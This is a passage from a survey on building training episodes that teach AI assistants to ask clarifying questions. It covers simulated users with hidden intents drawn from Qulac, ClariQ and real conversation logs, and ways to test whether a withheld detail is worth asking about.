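| Question | Is the user looking for a place to sell a used trombone? | A test question for the simulated user |
| Answer | "yes" | The reply it should give to that question |
| Relevance judgments | Web pages that suit this intent | Material for checking the final answer |

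The model sees only the query. If it asks "Do you want to buy a trombone or sell one?", the simulated user, which knows the hidden intent, replies that it wants to sell. The model can then list places that take used instruments, and a judge that has the intent description marks the answer correct. A model that immediately lists trombones for sale gets no credit.

The builder can reuse the query with the buying intent as the secret. If the two intents come up equally often, a model that always guesses scores 0.50 on average. A model that asks one question first scores 0.95, given the penalty of 0.05 per question from the article example. With Neil Young's four intents, guessing scores only 0.25 on average.

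The simulated user needs the intent description because the stored "yes" answers only one question. *Evaluating Mixed-initiative Conversational Search Systems via User Simulation* (2022) trained a language model on Qulac and ClariQ to write the crowd workers' answers from the query, the intent description and the question. Newer systems use similar records from other sources and simply instruct a language model to play the user. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the simulated user's instructions contain a line headed "What I meant". The simulated user replies in one sentence, or with "That is irrelevant" if its background information doesn't answer the question. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) draws one interpretation from each query's list and instructs the simulated user to answer the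 question without revealing that interpretation.

That instruction matters because the crowd workers often revealed the whole intent. For the query "euclid", one Qulac question is whether the user needs directions to Euclid Avenue. The worker answered no and added that they wanted information on the Greek mathematician. Many real people would reply like that, but a simulated user that does the same reveals its whole intent in reply to almost any question on the topic. Deng and colleagues' model exploited this kind of weakness.

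A very strict user causes the opposite problem. *ConvAI3* describes a user who types "Zurich zoo" and wants to know how many elephants it has. When asked about opening hours, the user answers just "no", so the assistant can discover what the user wants only by luck. Aliannejadi and colleagues call such exchanges relevant but unnatural, and planned to have people rate questions separately for naturalness and relevance.

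Records without an intent description need a different disclosure rule. For question-answering records, *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) has the simulated user give the recorded answer if the model's question means the same as the recorded one, and otherwise reply "irrelevant". A builder could apply this rule to the StackExchange data, but it would penalise many good questions and train the model to reproduce the one that a commenter happened to ask. Rao and Daumé had pairs of technical experts choose from ten questions for each of 500 posts. On about 85% of the posts, both experts accepted more than two of the same questions, but their agreement on the single best one was poor (kappa 0.15).

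### What the results show

Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues tested whether questions help by adding the question and its answer to the query, searching again and checking the results against TREC's relevance judgments. With the query alone, the first result was relevant in 19% of cases. With the best available question, chosen in hindsight, it was relevant in 50%. (That is a gain of 158%, although the abstract gives it as over 170%.)

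Their trained model, which had to choose a question without knowing the answer, did less well. In the main comparison, the first result was relevant in 18.4% of cases with the query alone, 26.6% with the model's questions and 38.2% with the best ones, so the model achieved about two fifths of the possible gain. The worst questions lowered the figure to 14.5%, probably because the search component uses the words of the question as well as the answer. For example, a question about Euclid Avenue adds "avenue" to the search even when the user has said no.

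The benefit is also larger when the user sees fewer results. The best questions raised nDCG, a score that gives more credit to relevant pages near the top of a list, by 119% for the first result, 66% for the top five and 41% for the top twenty. This supports the argument that an assistant with one reply has more to gain from asking than a search engine with a page of links.

There are few more recent results. *STYLE* (2024) trained a system to decide when to ask and tested it on four collections, including ClariQ. It measured the benefit of asking by how far the target document moved in the ranking after the user's answer. On ClariQ, the benefit shrank with each turn, and the system asked less as the benefit shrank. On MSDialog, a set of technical support conversations, the benefit was around −20 and the system hardly asked at all. So a model can learn from this kind of feedback to stop asking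 when questions no longer help.

*RAC* (2026) trains a model to prefer clarifying questions that are faithful to the passages a search has found, and reports that its questions are better than those from earlier methods. But better questions don't necessarily lead to better final answers. There seems to be no published result yet for a chat assistant trained by reinforcement learning with a simulated user whose hidden intent comes from Qulac or ClariQ.

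### Weaknesses as training data

People other than the searchers wrote the intents. Qulac's intents come from TREC, and the workers who wrote questions found possible meanings in search results and autocomplete suggestions. The data therefore covers what the web had pages about. An intent that few people share, or one the searcher couldn't put into words, would rarely appear. The workers who wrote the answers had to imagine someone else's need from a single sentence. For example, when asked about the origins of dark chocolate, one ClariQ worker replied that dark chocolate can lower your blood pressure.

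Each intent is so short that one good question usually uncovers all of it, whereas a VagueBench request can hide several details. Search intents can therefore teach a model to ask "which of these do you mean?", but not to ask about several details, such as a budget, a deadline and a format.

The longer conversations don't fix this, because software assembled nearly all of them from single questions and answers. ClariQ has about 1.6 million assembled conversations and only 499 three-turn dialogues with real people. Qulac's workers answered each question without seeing earlier ones, so the user in the assembled conversations repeats itself. In one conversation about a wedding budget calculator, the user mentions wanting a spreadsheet in all three answers. A language model playing the user can avoid this, since its input includes its earlier answers.

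Search results are also a poor way to score questions when training an assistant. If the question's words are used in the search, the model can raise its reward by packing the question with search terms, even if no one could answer it. Scoring the question by how well its words match the recorded one is no better. *Conversational Information Seeking* describes such scores as unreliable for clarifying questions.

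Current models have probably also read some of these queries next to their intents, since TREC's lists date from 2009 to 2014 and Qulac has been public since 2019. A memorised list doesn't reveal which intent the builder drew, but it gives the model the possibilities, and Gao and colleagues found that thinking those up was the hard part. A model could therefore do well on "trombone for sale" and badly on a request nobody has written a list for. To detect this, the builder needs new queries with newly written intents, because the model may also know any of the 198 queries held back for testing.

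### What has replaced them

*Clarify-Then-Search* (2026) keeps the structure of Qulac but replaces its weakest part, the scoring. It pairs a full query, which is the hidden intent, with a blurred version. A model reads the blurred query and asks one to three questions, and a simulated user answers from the hidden intent without making anything up. Another model, which sees only the blurred query and the answers, writes a new query for a search system to run. The score depends on how many of the expected facts appear in the result. Only the question-asking model changes between tests, so differences in score should come from the questions. However, one model, ERNIE-4.5-Turbo, plays the user, rewrites the query, extracts the facts and judges the result, which risks the same repeated misreadings as the single model in M R and colleagues' study.

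*IntentRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to ask questions before it researches and writes a long report. It allows up to nine rounds, far more than Qulac's records support. Software compares each question with the earlier ones and with the user's real intents to catch repeated or irrelevant questions, and Gemini 3 Pro writes replies in a human style. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) tests models with users who are less cooperative than Qulac's workers. One type of user is precise, while the others are vague, go off topic, contradict themselves, give wrong facts or refuse to clarify.

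Work on assistants and agents has moved further from search. Zhang and colleagues object that sets like Qulac and ClariQ cover little of what people leave out when they talk to an assistant. Pu and colleagues object that asking a question has almost no downside in ClariQ's short exchanges, while an agent's question can hold up hours of work. Both are right about the gaps, but Qulac has nearly four full specifications for every query, while VagueBench has only one for each vague request. When people who want different things can use the same words, a model can't do well by learning one good guess for each request.

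## Hidden intents recovered from later turns of real conversations

In real conversation logs, unlike in Qulac, the person who made the request often supplies the missing detail a few messages later. Suppose someone asks an assistant for a recipe, gets it in cups and ounces, and replies "no, in metric units". They almost certainly wanted metric units from the start, so the log contains both a real underspecified request and the detail it lacked. VagueBench also starts from real requests, but its builders remove the details themselves.

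Users often follow up with feedback on an answer. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) sorts the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. About 27% of the messages open a conversation, 40% make a new request, and 26.5% return to an earlier request with feedback on the answer.

### From a log to an episode

The procedure has five steps:

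1. Choose a conversation in which the user comes back to the opening request.
2. List every requirement the user states after the first message, with the words that support it.
3. Judge which of these requirements the user already had when typing the first message.
4. Merge those with the opening request into a full specification, leaving out anything the user later withdrew.
5. Send only the first message to the model in training, and give the simulated user the rest as the hidden intent.

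Step 3 is the hardest. A useful test is whether the user would have given the same detail if the assistant had asked before answering. Sometimes the user's wording makes this clear. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) quotes students correcting ChatGPT with messages such as "no i mean without using boolean", and a student who writes that probably knew about the restriction from the start. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) labels users who clarify their own earlier message separately from those who want an answer redone or continued.

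*ThoughtTrace* (2026) distinguishes revisions of an earlier task from new variations on it and extensions that build on the answer. Revisions are the best place to look for hidden details, while extensions are more likely to contain wishes prompted by the answer. But people also revise requests because they have changed their minds, so a builder still has to judge each requirement separately.

### A worked conversation

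In this invented example, a user opens with "give me a banana bread recipe". The assistant gives a recipe that uses cup measurements and includes walnuts, and suggests a maple glaze. The user then sends four more messages.

| Later message | Did the user want this at the start? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "no, in metric units" | Yes | People know how they measure ingredients |
| "my son's allergic to nuts, take out the walnuts" | Yes | The allergy is older than the conversation |
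| "ooh yes, add the glaze" | No | The assistant suggested it |
| "can you make it muffins?" | Unclear | The idea may have come from reading the recipe |

The full specification is a banana bread recipe in metric units without nuts. It excludes the glaze because the model could earn credit for it only by asking about something the user hadn't thought of yet.

Whether to include the muffins is harder to decide. Leaving them out would penalise a model for asking "loaf or muffins?", which may be a good question. The builder has so many other conversations that this one can be discarded.

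In the replay, the model sees only the first message. If it asks about allergies and units, the simulated user gives both hidden details. But the model can also meet the allergy requirement by luck, without asking, if it gives a plain recipe without nuts. In the original conversation, the user mentioned the allergy only because the assistant had added walnuts.

A general weakness of the procedure is that follow-ups mostly reveal the requirements the original assistant got wrong. If the user also hates raisins but the recipe had none, the log doesn't include that preference, and the simulated user can't answer a question about it.

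The problem is worse in WildChat because its conversations, from April 2023 to May 2024, were with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Current models make different mistakes, so some of the users' corrections are about details that a newer model would get right without asking.

### Summaries of whole conversations

The largest collection of intents taken from WildChat leaves out the details this procedure needs. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o read 384,336 conversations and summarise the user's overall goal in each. They had it omit the specifics because a simulated user given all the details tends to repeat them word for word.

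UserLM-8b, a model trained using the summaries, writes the user's side of a conversation and spreads its requests over several messages, much as people do. As the assistant in maths and coding tasks, GPT-4o scored 57.4% when UserLM-8b played the user and 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o did.

UserLM-8b was also much more likely than the GPT-4o user to make demands that weren't in the task (43.8% against 1.1%), such as asking for particular function names or banning certain built-in functions. Real users do this too, but in a training episode the full specification doesn't include these demands, so the check can't score them.

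*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to training an assistant this way. A language model summarised the user's goal in each WildChat conversation. The simulated user and the judges that gave the reward saw the summary, but the assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, did not. In one version, the simulated user wrote every user message, while in another, each conversation opened with a real first message from WildChat.

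On WildBench, a test made from difficult real requests, the assistant trained with invented first messages beat the untrained one in 55.4% of comparisons, and the assistant trained with real first messages beat it in 59.9%. Real first messages seem to help a little. Replacing the model that played the user with one fine-tuned on WildChat users' messages helped more (68.4%), and only the assistant trained with this fine-tuned model improved in a study with 283 people.

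These results measure answer quality but don't show whether the assistants learned to ask questions. The hidden summaries also describe broad goals, such as wanting a text rewritten concisely. A judge can use such a summary to check whether the rewrite is concise, but not to tell whether the user wanted metric units.

### Coding sessions

*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recovers requirements in much more detail from logs of coding agents. To do the merging in step 4, its software, SessionFarmer, reads everything a developer wrote during a piece of work and lists the requirements still in force at the end, citing the messages that support each one. A second check compares the list with the transcript, and tasks that still fail after two revisions are thrown out.

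They found that 87.6% of their tasks depend on requirements that the developer added, clarified or revised after the opening message. For a set of tasks built from a company's records, the engineers who wrote the code approved over 94% of the task boundaries, requirement lists and quality criteria they reviewed.

However, SessionFarmer's list describes what the developer wanted by the end, so it includes proposals from the agent that the developer approved, which are the coding equivalent of the maple glaze. Lu and colleagues also give the tested agent the complete list at the start, so the agent has nothing to ask about.

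Two other projects replay the real opening request. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, turned 11,260 recorded sessions into only 109 tasks because most sessions lacked a recoverable version of the code, a clear goal or a result they could check. After each turn by the agent, their simulated user either sends a message based on the recorded ones or stays silent.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replaces this script with a list of the things the user wanted. Each item has criteria for satisfying it and, where needed, the conditions that led the user to raise it. For example, if the original developer objected to an agent saving its changes too early, the simulated developer objects only if the new agent does the same. The criteria can also come from results the user accepted without comment, which partly solves the raisin problem.

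The conditions could also help with step 3. If a user asked for something only after learning a new fact from the agent, the request probably doesn't belong in the hidden intent. But a condition describes when the user mentioned a wish, which may be long after they first had it, as with the allergy that came up only when the walnuts appeared.

Both projects built their replays to compare agents. No published training set seems to pair real opening requests with details from later turns and reward a model for asking about them. Someone could build one from existing parts by combining Kim and colleagues' simulated user with a check for requirements that the agent itself suggested.

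Users' edits are another possible source of hidden intents. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions and found that only 59.4% of the code written by agents made it into the developers' saved versions. When a developer rewrites a line, the new line may reveal an unstated preference. Deletions are more common but less informative, because they reveal only what the developer didn't want.

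### How noisy follow-ups are

Estimates of how often users complain or correct the assistant vary widely, even when researchers use the same logs. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label 238,636 later messages from WildChat, and the model marked 14.15% as critiques, 1.26% as praise and the rest as neutral. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* classifies about 36% of the messages after the first as second attempts with feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled 109 conversations by hand and counted more than half of the later messages as feedback.

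Much of the difference comes from definitions. Liu and colleagues also count requests for information that the answer left out, while the 14% covers only pushback, corrections and complaints. Neither figure is the share of messages that reveal a hidden detail. One critique in the WildChat labels, "try something different", contains no requirement. A user who notices that an answer is incomplete may also just rephrase the request, which the critique label can miss.

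Liu and colleagues also tested how well GPT-4o-mini finds feedback. It caught only 35.9% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged did contain it. A newer model would probably do better. But the human annotators also disagreed a fair amount about the type of feedback (kappa 0.60), and deciding whether a wish existed before the conversation is harder than identifying the type of feedback.

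They then tried training on the feedback. For 20,000 conversations, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new answer to the message that had been answered badly, with or without being shown the user's complaint. They fine-tuned two small models on these answers and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, and on WildBench. The table shows the scores after training on WildChat (higher is better).

| Training answers | Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | Vicuna-7B, WildBench | Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | Mistral-7B, WildBench |
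|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Written without the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Written with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint in training helped on the short questions and hurt on the longer ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear, and that training a model to infer unspoken wishes may make it follow clear instructions less closely. This is plausible, because the training teaches the model to apply one user's correction to everyone who types a similar message, so one family's nut allergy changes the recipe for all of them. Training episodes in which the model can ask questions avoid this problem in principle, though nobody seems to have tested them on these logs.

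### Wants that form during the conversation

Some requirements that appear in later turns did not exist at the start. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) cites research on "criteria drift", in which people's standards shift as they see the model's output. Someone who asks for a poem may discover that they dislike rhyme only after reading one that rhymes. No question before the first draft would have revealed that preference, and a simulated user that had it from the start would teach the model to expect answers that real people can't give.

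How often this happens probably depends on the task. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to sort coding sessions by the user's behaviour. It labelled the user as changing goals partway through in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of other sessions. The most common type of user had a stable goal and kept correcting the details, though these users may have thought of some of those details only after reading the agent's code.

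A cautious dataset builder can keep only facts about the user's situation, such as an allergy, a deadline or a software version, because these were nearly always true before the conversation began. But this teaches the model to ask about facts and gives it little practice asking about the user's taste, which matters more in writing and design.

WildChat also labels each conversation with a hashed IP address, so a task builder could check whether the same person asked for metric units the week before. An earlier request would be good evidence that the preference already existed.

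### What a log leaves out

People who are unhappy with an answer often just leave, so the procedure learns only from users who wrote again. Those who gave up may have left more out of their requests. Baumann and colleagues report an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100 for their recorded sessions, and estimate that it would fall to 58.6 if missing, abandoned sessions made up 20% of the total and scored zero.

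The logs also contain few examples of users answering questions, because the assistants seldom asked any. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Speaks Louder*, sorted user messages from another large chat log into six types. Messages that started or amended a task made up 81.4%. The other four types, which include supplying information the assistant requested, together made up 18.6%.

A builder can learn from a log that the user wanted metric units, but not how the user would have replied if asked "what units do you use?" The user might have answered "grams", ignored the question or complained about being asked, so the simulated user has to invent the reply.

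Kim and colleagues' results suggest that simulated replies can differ substantially from what real users write. They gave their simulator the real conversation up to each user message and had a judge compare its reply with what the user actually wrote. The average similarity was 53.2 out of 100, and it fell to 44.9 when the simulator wrote three replies in a row. In 52.2% of replays, the simulated user asked for extra work that the real one never requested. Builders could run the same test on just the messages that answer an assistant's question, which matter most for this kind of training.

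### Consent and privacy

WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT, and the developers in SWE-chat chose to install software that publishes their sessions. People who agree to share their conversations may ask for different things from people who don't, and Baumann and colleagues describe the developers in SWE-chat as early adopters. AI companies hold far more conversations, but outside researchers can't normally use them.

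Removing private material can also remove the data the procedure needs. *AgentLogs* (2026) reports that TraceLab, another collection of coding logs, was released without the developers' messages or the agents' output, which leaves no requests to replay. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which examines 20,574 real sessions, removes only names, email addresses, passwords and similar secrets from its records. That works for coding because a developer's name rarely affects the task.

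In everyday conversations, the hidden detail is often private. If it is a son's nut allergy, deleting it protects the family but leaves the simulated user unable to answer when the model asks about allergies. The dataset's builder could replace it with an invented egg allergy, which would preserve the reason for asking without recording the child's real allergy.

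## Whether a withheld detail is needed and can be got by asking

Wherever a hidden detail comes from, a builder has to check that it is worth asking about before putting it in an episode.

### Necessary, guessable and recoverable

A detail is *necessary* if its value changes which answer or action is right. It is *guessable* if the model can infer it from context or common defaults, and *recoverable* if the user knows it and will give it when asked a reasonable question. The best details to hide are necessary, recoverable and hard to guess.

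A detail can be unnecessary even though it affects the outcome. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan et al., 2026) describes a planning task in which a candy maker wants the most profitable blend of ingredients and the model has an outdated price for glucose syrup. With the true price, the best possible profit falls from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so asking about the price could not lead to a better blend.

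A necessary detail can still be guessable. If someone asks for a budget for a school fair in Dublin, the figures have to be in the right currency, but the model can safely assume euros.

A model can also need a detail that the user can't provide. If someone reports that a web application crashes, the fix may depend on the order in which its internal components handle a request. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), who trained a model to ask about software problems, use a question about this order as an example of one that a typical user can't answer.

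### The value of a question

M R and colleagues define the value of a question as

V(a | h) = E[ max_y E[U(y) | h, a, o] ] − max_y E[U(y) | h]

Here h is the conversation so far, a is the question, o is the user's answer, y is the model's final output, and U(y) is how good y is for the user. E is an average over what the model doesn't know, and max_y means the model picks the output with the highest average. The value of a question is how much better the result will be, on average, if the model chooses its output after hearing the answer instead of now.

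Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a hotel for a conference in Lyon and gives the dates. A central hotel without parking is worth 1 to someone who comes by train and 0 to someone who drives. A hotel on the outskirts with parking is worth 0.7 to either. If 20% of visitors drive, the assistant's best choice without asking is the central hotel, worth 0.8 on average. If it first asks whether the user will drive, it can book the central hotel for the 80% who won't and the outlying one for the 20% who will, for an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94. The table uses the penalty of 0.05 per question from the article example.

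| Question | Result without asking | Result after asking | Value | Value minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you coming by car?" | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| "Is your talk in the morning or the afternoon?" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.05 |

The question about the talk is useless because the assistant would book the same hotel whatever the answer. But if half the talks are in the morning, the answer gives 1 bit of information, more than the 0.72 bits from the answer about the car. A reward based only on information, like the one Kriz and colleagues used for Twenty Questions, would therefore be higher for the useless question.

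The formula also covers details that the model can guess or that the user can't supply. If the conference is in Venice, where perhaps 2% of visitors need parking at their hotel, asking about the car raises the result only from 0.98 to 0.994, which is too little to justify the penalty for asking. If the user is booking for a colleague and doesn't know how they will travel, asking doesn't improve the result at all.

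*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* compares asking with acting and letting the user correct a mistake. Suppose a driver who gets the central hotel can have it changed, but the trouble of doing so lowers the value by 0.10. Acting first is then worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.10) = 0.92, while asking first is worth 0.94 − 0.05 = 0.89. Acting first is better when corrections are this easy, so what an episode teaches depends partly on how the simulated user reacts to a wrong answer.

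The method estimates these values by having a language model generate possible user preferences and replies. In tests on household tasks with simulated users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model.

A task builder usually can't calculate the value exactly, because doing so requires a number for every possible result and a probability for each thing the user might want. Researchers have instead found four ways to check whether a detail is needed.

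### Running agents without the detail

Pu and colleagues test each incomplete task by having an agent try it several times without asking questions. They record which of the task's checkpoints each attempt passed, called its end state, and then sort the tasks into four classes. The counts are for 233 candidates they made by deleting details from the office tasks.

| Class | Successful attempts | End states | Candidates |
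|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | None | Any | 146 |
| Divergent | Some | More than one | 54 |
| Benign | All | One | 15 |
| New task | None | One, and it completes the task as now written | 18 |

The last class covers deletions that leave a different but complete request. If the original request is for all users aged 18 to 34 and the builder deletes the ages, the agent returns all users. That answer fails the original check but satisfies the new request. Training on such a task would teach a model to ask about age limits whenever someone wants a list of users. Counting failures can't distinguish these tasks from outcome-critical ones, so a language model judges whether all the attempts reached the same answer and whether that answer satisfies the new request. Pu and colleagues discard the tasks it identifies.

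The trials test together whether a detail is needed and whether the agent can guess it. A task is benign if the detail doesn't matter or if the agent always guesses it, and either is a reason not to expect a question. But an agent may also fail because the task is hard. On the outcome-critical tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 100% with the complete request, 14% without the missing details and 70% when it could ask for them, which is strong evidence that the details were necessary and could be got by asking. On the outcome-critical office tasks, the same model solved 54%, 7% and 20%, so many of its failures there had other causes.

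Chance can also make a task look outcome-critical, because an agent that succeeds a quarter of the time will fail three attempts in a row 42% of the time. For the office tasks, a single model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose the details, rewrote the requests, made the attempts and judged which were new tasks. More attempts by several agents would make the labels more reliable.

### Proving that the detail is missing

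For some problems, a builder can prove that the answer depends on the missing detail. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) represents a problem as a set of variables, some with known values, and a set of rules that connect them. A problem is underspecified if the known values and the rules don't determine the value of the target variable.

In one example from the paper, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has left. If she started with x₀ eggs, ate x₁ and has y left, then y = x₀ − x₁ and x₁ = 1. The problem doesn't give x₀, so y is unknown. The model can ask for x₀, ask for x₁ or ask nothing, and only asking for x₀ is right.

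Li and colleagues use problems that can be solved once one missing value is known. Their logic problems ask whether an imaginary person has some property. To make one, a program works backwards through the rules to find which facts would make the answer yes and which would make it no. It then withholds a fact whose value decides between the two and checks that the problem can't be solved without it. Other problems cover maths and block-stacking. Models from early 2025 picked the right question in over 80% of the maths problems but under 50% of the logic and block-stacking problems. They sometimes picked the wrong question even for problems they could solve when nothing was withheld.

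Unlike an agent trial, the proof doesn't depend on how capable any model is. It also ensures that getting one value from the user is enough, provided that the user knows it. But a provably missing value can still be easy to guess. If it is true or false, a guess will be right about half the time. The method also works only for problems that a builder can write as precise rules, which excludes most requests for an article or a travel plan.

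### Finding facts that change the best plan

Tang and colleagues cover more practical tasks, such as delivery routes, staff rosters and production plans. The model receives a request and some records, and a simulated user has facts that are missing from the records or recorded incorrectly. An optimisation solver, a program that finds the best plan under a set of rules, calculates how much each fact matters.

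The solver first gives every plan a loss. A plan that can't be carried out has a loss of 1, and any other plan's loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, up to 1. The importance of a fact is its *regret*:

regret = min over plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)

Without information on whether the fact holds, the model picks the plan with the smallest loss in its worse case, and that loss is the regret. If one plan is best either way, the regret is 0 and the fact is unnecessary.

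In one task, a dispatcher wants the shortest routes for two passenger vehicles. The solver calculates each hidden fact's regret twice, once for a model that knows only the records and once for a model that knows every other hidden fact.

| Hidden fact | Regret, knowing only the records | Regret, knowing the other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, not 11:40 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
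| No ride may last longer than 25 minutes | 0 | 0.141 |
| Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 | 0 | 0 |

The first fact has a regret of 0.353 because the best routes that get vehicle 1 back by 10:00 are 35.3% longer than the best routes without that rule. The fact about vehicle 2 looks just as important but changes nothing. Tang and colleagues call such a fact a *twin*, and 95 of the 235 hidden facts in their 43 tasks are twins. A model that asks about everything will learn the twins too.

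A builder can't always check details one at a time. The ride limit has no effect on its own, so a builder who tested it alone would discard it, but it matters once the other facts hold. Tang and colleagues count a fact as relevant if either regret is above 0. This test could still miss a fact that matters only when the model knows some of the others.

Regret doesn't depend on how likely a fact is. This helps the builder, who rarely knows the likelihood, but a fact nobody would expect can have the same regret as one everyone would assume. Tang and colleagues partly deal with this by checking whether any of the best plans under the incomplete records is still the best under the true conditions. If one is, a model could get full marks without asking.

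When the four tested models had every fact at the start, 5% to 28% of their first plans couldn't be carried out. When they had to ask, 58% to 98% couldn't. The three models that asked regularly learned 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of the twins, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the facts that mattered. On the 17 largest tasks with exact solutions, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

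*Ask Before You Optimize* (2026) uses a looser test for similar problems. It counts a question as correct if the answer gives a business fact that can change how the problem should be formulated. A question about the glucose price would pass, since the price changes a number in the formulation, although it doesn't change the blend.

Solver calculations have not yet proved useful for choosing questions. *SAILOR* (2026) describes an assistant that uses a solver to rank its questions. Removing the ranking made a difference too small to detect with the paper's samples. Most of the assistant's errors came from translating the user's words into a mathematical problem. A solver can still supply reliable training labels, but no published result appears to show that a model trained on them asks better questions.

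### Estimating importance from software tasks

For software problems, where no solver can find the best repair, Vijayvargiya and colleagues estimate which kinds of information matter. They read 112 real problem reports that experts had marked badly underspecified and found six kinds of missing information, including error messages, expected behaviour and the steps that reproduce the problem. GPT-5 rewrote 500 complete reports three times each, leaving out a random selection of these kinds. An agent given 700 of the rewritten reports repaired the software in 23.7% of cases, compared with 43.8% when given the complete reports.

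Vijayvargiya and colleagues divided this loss among the six kinds using *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for sharing out a team's result among its members. Each member's share is the average of what it adds to every possible combination of the others. They trained a predictor to estimate success from which kinds were present, then calculated the shares from its predictions. Error information had the largest average effect (0.183), followed by implementation details (0.098). Expected behaviour had a smaller effect (0.057). The margins of error overlap, so the order is uncertain.

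They also argue that people often leave out things that matter less to agents. In their text, expected behaviour is the most common omission, missing from 65% of the 112 reports, while error information is missing from 33%. Their table swaps the two figures. If the table is right, error information is both the most common omission and the most important, and the argument is much weaker.

This method is practical when a builder has hundreds of similar tasks and a way to test the result. But it measures how important a kind of information is overall. One error message may be essential while another repeats what the report already says, so a builder would still need an agent trial to check a particular case.

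### Whether the user can answer

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also check whether a question can recover a withheld detail. A language model compares each question with the incomplete report and the complete one. The question is *answerable* if only the complete report contains the answer, *redundant* if the incomplete report already contains it, and *unanswerable* if neither does. Answerable questions tend to ask for something the user can see or copy, such as an error message or the Python version. Unanswerable ones tend to ask about internal workings or for a judgment, such as which version would be best.

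They used these findings to train Qwen3-8B. The reward had four equal parts: avoiding redundant questions, avoiding generic ones, asking answerable ones, and asking about the kinds of information with the largest Shapley values. A set of questions that did badly on one part got no credit for the later parts. Running the repair agent for every set of questions would have been too slow, so the reward never used the final result. The table shows the results on 250 incomplete reports, with another model doing the repairs.

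| Who asks the questions | Repaired (%) | Answerable questions (%) | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4 | – | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| Trained model | 36.8 | 37.3 | 3.0 |
| Trained without the answerability reward | 24.4 | 34.1 | 2.5 |
| Trained without the importance reward | 32.0 | 39.0 | 2.2 |
| Nobody, but the report is complete | 41.6 | – | 0 |

The trained model repaired three more cases than GPT-5, which could easily be chance, but it asked 41% fewer questions. Asking questions closed three quarters of the gap in results between incomplete and complete reports.

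Removing the answerability reward eliminated nearly all of the gain. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by filling its input with useless text. But the agent still did slightly better than with no questions, so the result shows only that those questions didn't help much. The share of answerable questions fell by just three points, which seems too little to explain a 12-point drop in repairs. Some other difference between the training runs may have contributed.

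Their test also underestimates what users can find out. In one problem about extra spaces in a PDF, a question asked, among other things, whether the spaces also appeared in the web version. The judge marked it as unanswerable, but a real user could open the web version and look. The picture descriptions and VagueBench had the same flaw with details that nobody had written down.

### Whether the answer is already available

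Some details are missing from the latest message but not from the conversation. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, built 256 conversations with four tasks each, based on patterns in real user logs. They leave information out of a message in three ways:

- An earlier message contains part of what the task needs, as when someone asks about the weather in Lisbon and then types "and on Friday?"
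- The message uses a word like "it" for something mentioned earlier.
- The missing information is more than two turns back.

In these cases, the model should reread the conversation. Other tasks in the same conversations can't be done without asking, so a model that always asks or never asks will do badly. None of the 57 models completed all four tasks in more than 15% of the conversations. GPT-5 correctly handled only 32% of the tasks that needed a question. Its accuracy fell from 62% on the first task in a conversation to 39% on the fourth. Missing information may not be the only cause of the drop, because Yu and colleagues mix several difficulties.

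A builder who removes a detail from a later message should therefore search the earlier ones for it. In agent tasks, the detail may also still be in the files, since Pu and colleagues edit only the request. Their trials reveal this only if the agent looks there. If the agent fails because it never opened the right folder, a detail it could have found will look outcome-critical, and training will then teach the model to ask for something it should look up.

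### Whether people mention it

A user may know a detail and still not offer it. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the user in 79 sessions on 22 of their tasks. Participants could see the hidden facts and whether the model's plan would work. After an incorrect plan, 43% of the human replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. An ordinary language model playing the same role did this in 7% of its replies.

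The 43% isn't the share of facts that people can't supply. Participants were asked to answer only questions about a specific object or person, which may have discouraged them from explaining. Real users don't have a list in front of them either, so they may forget facts as well as withhold them.

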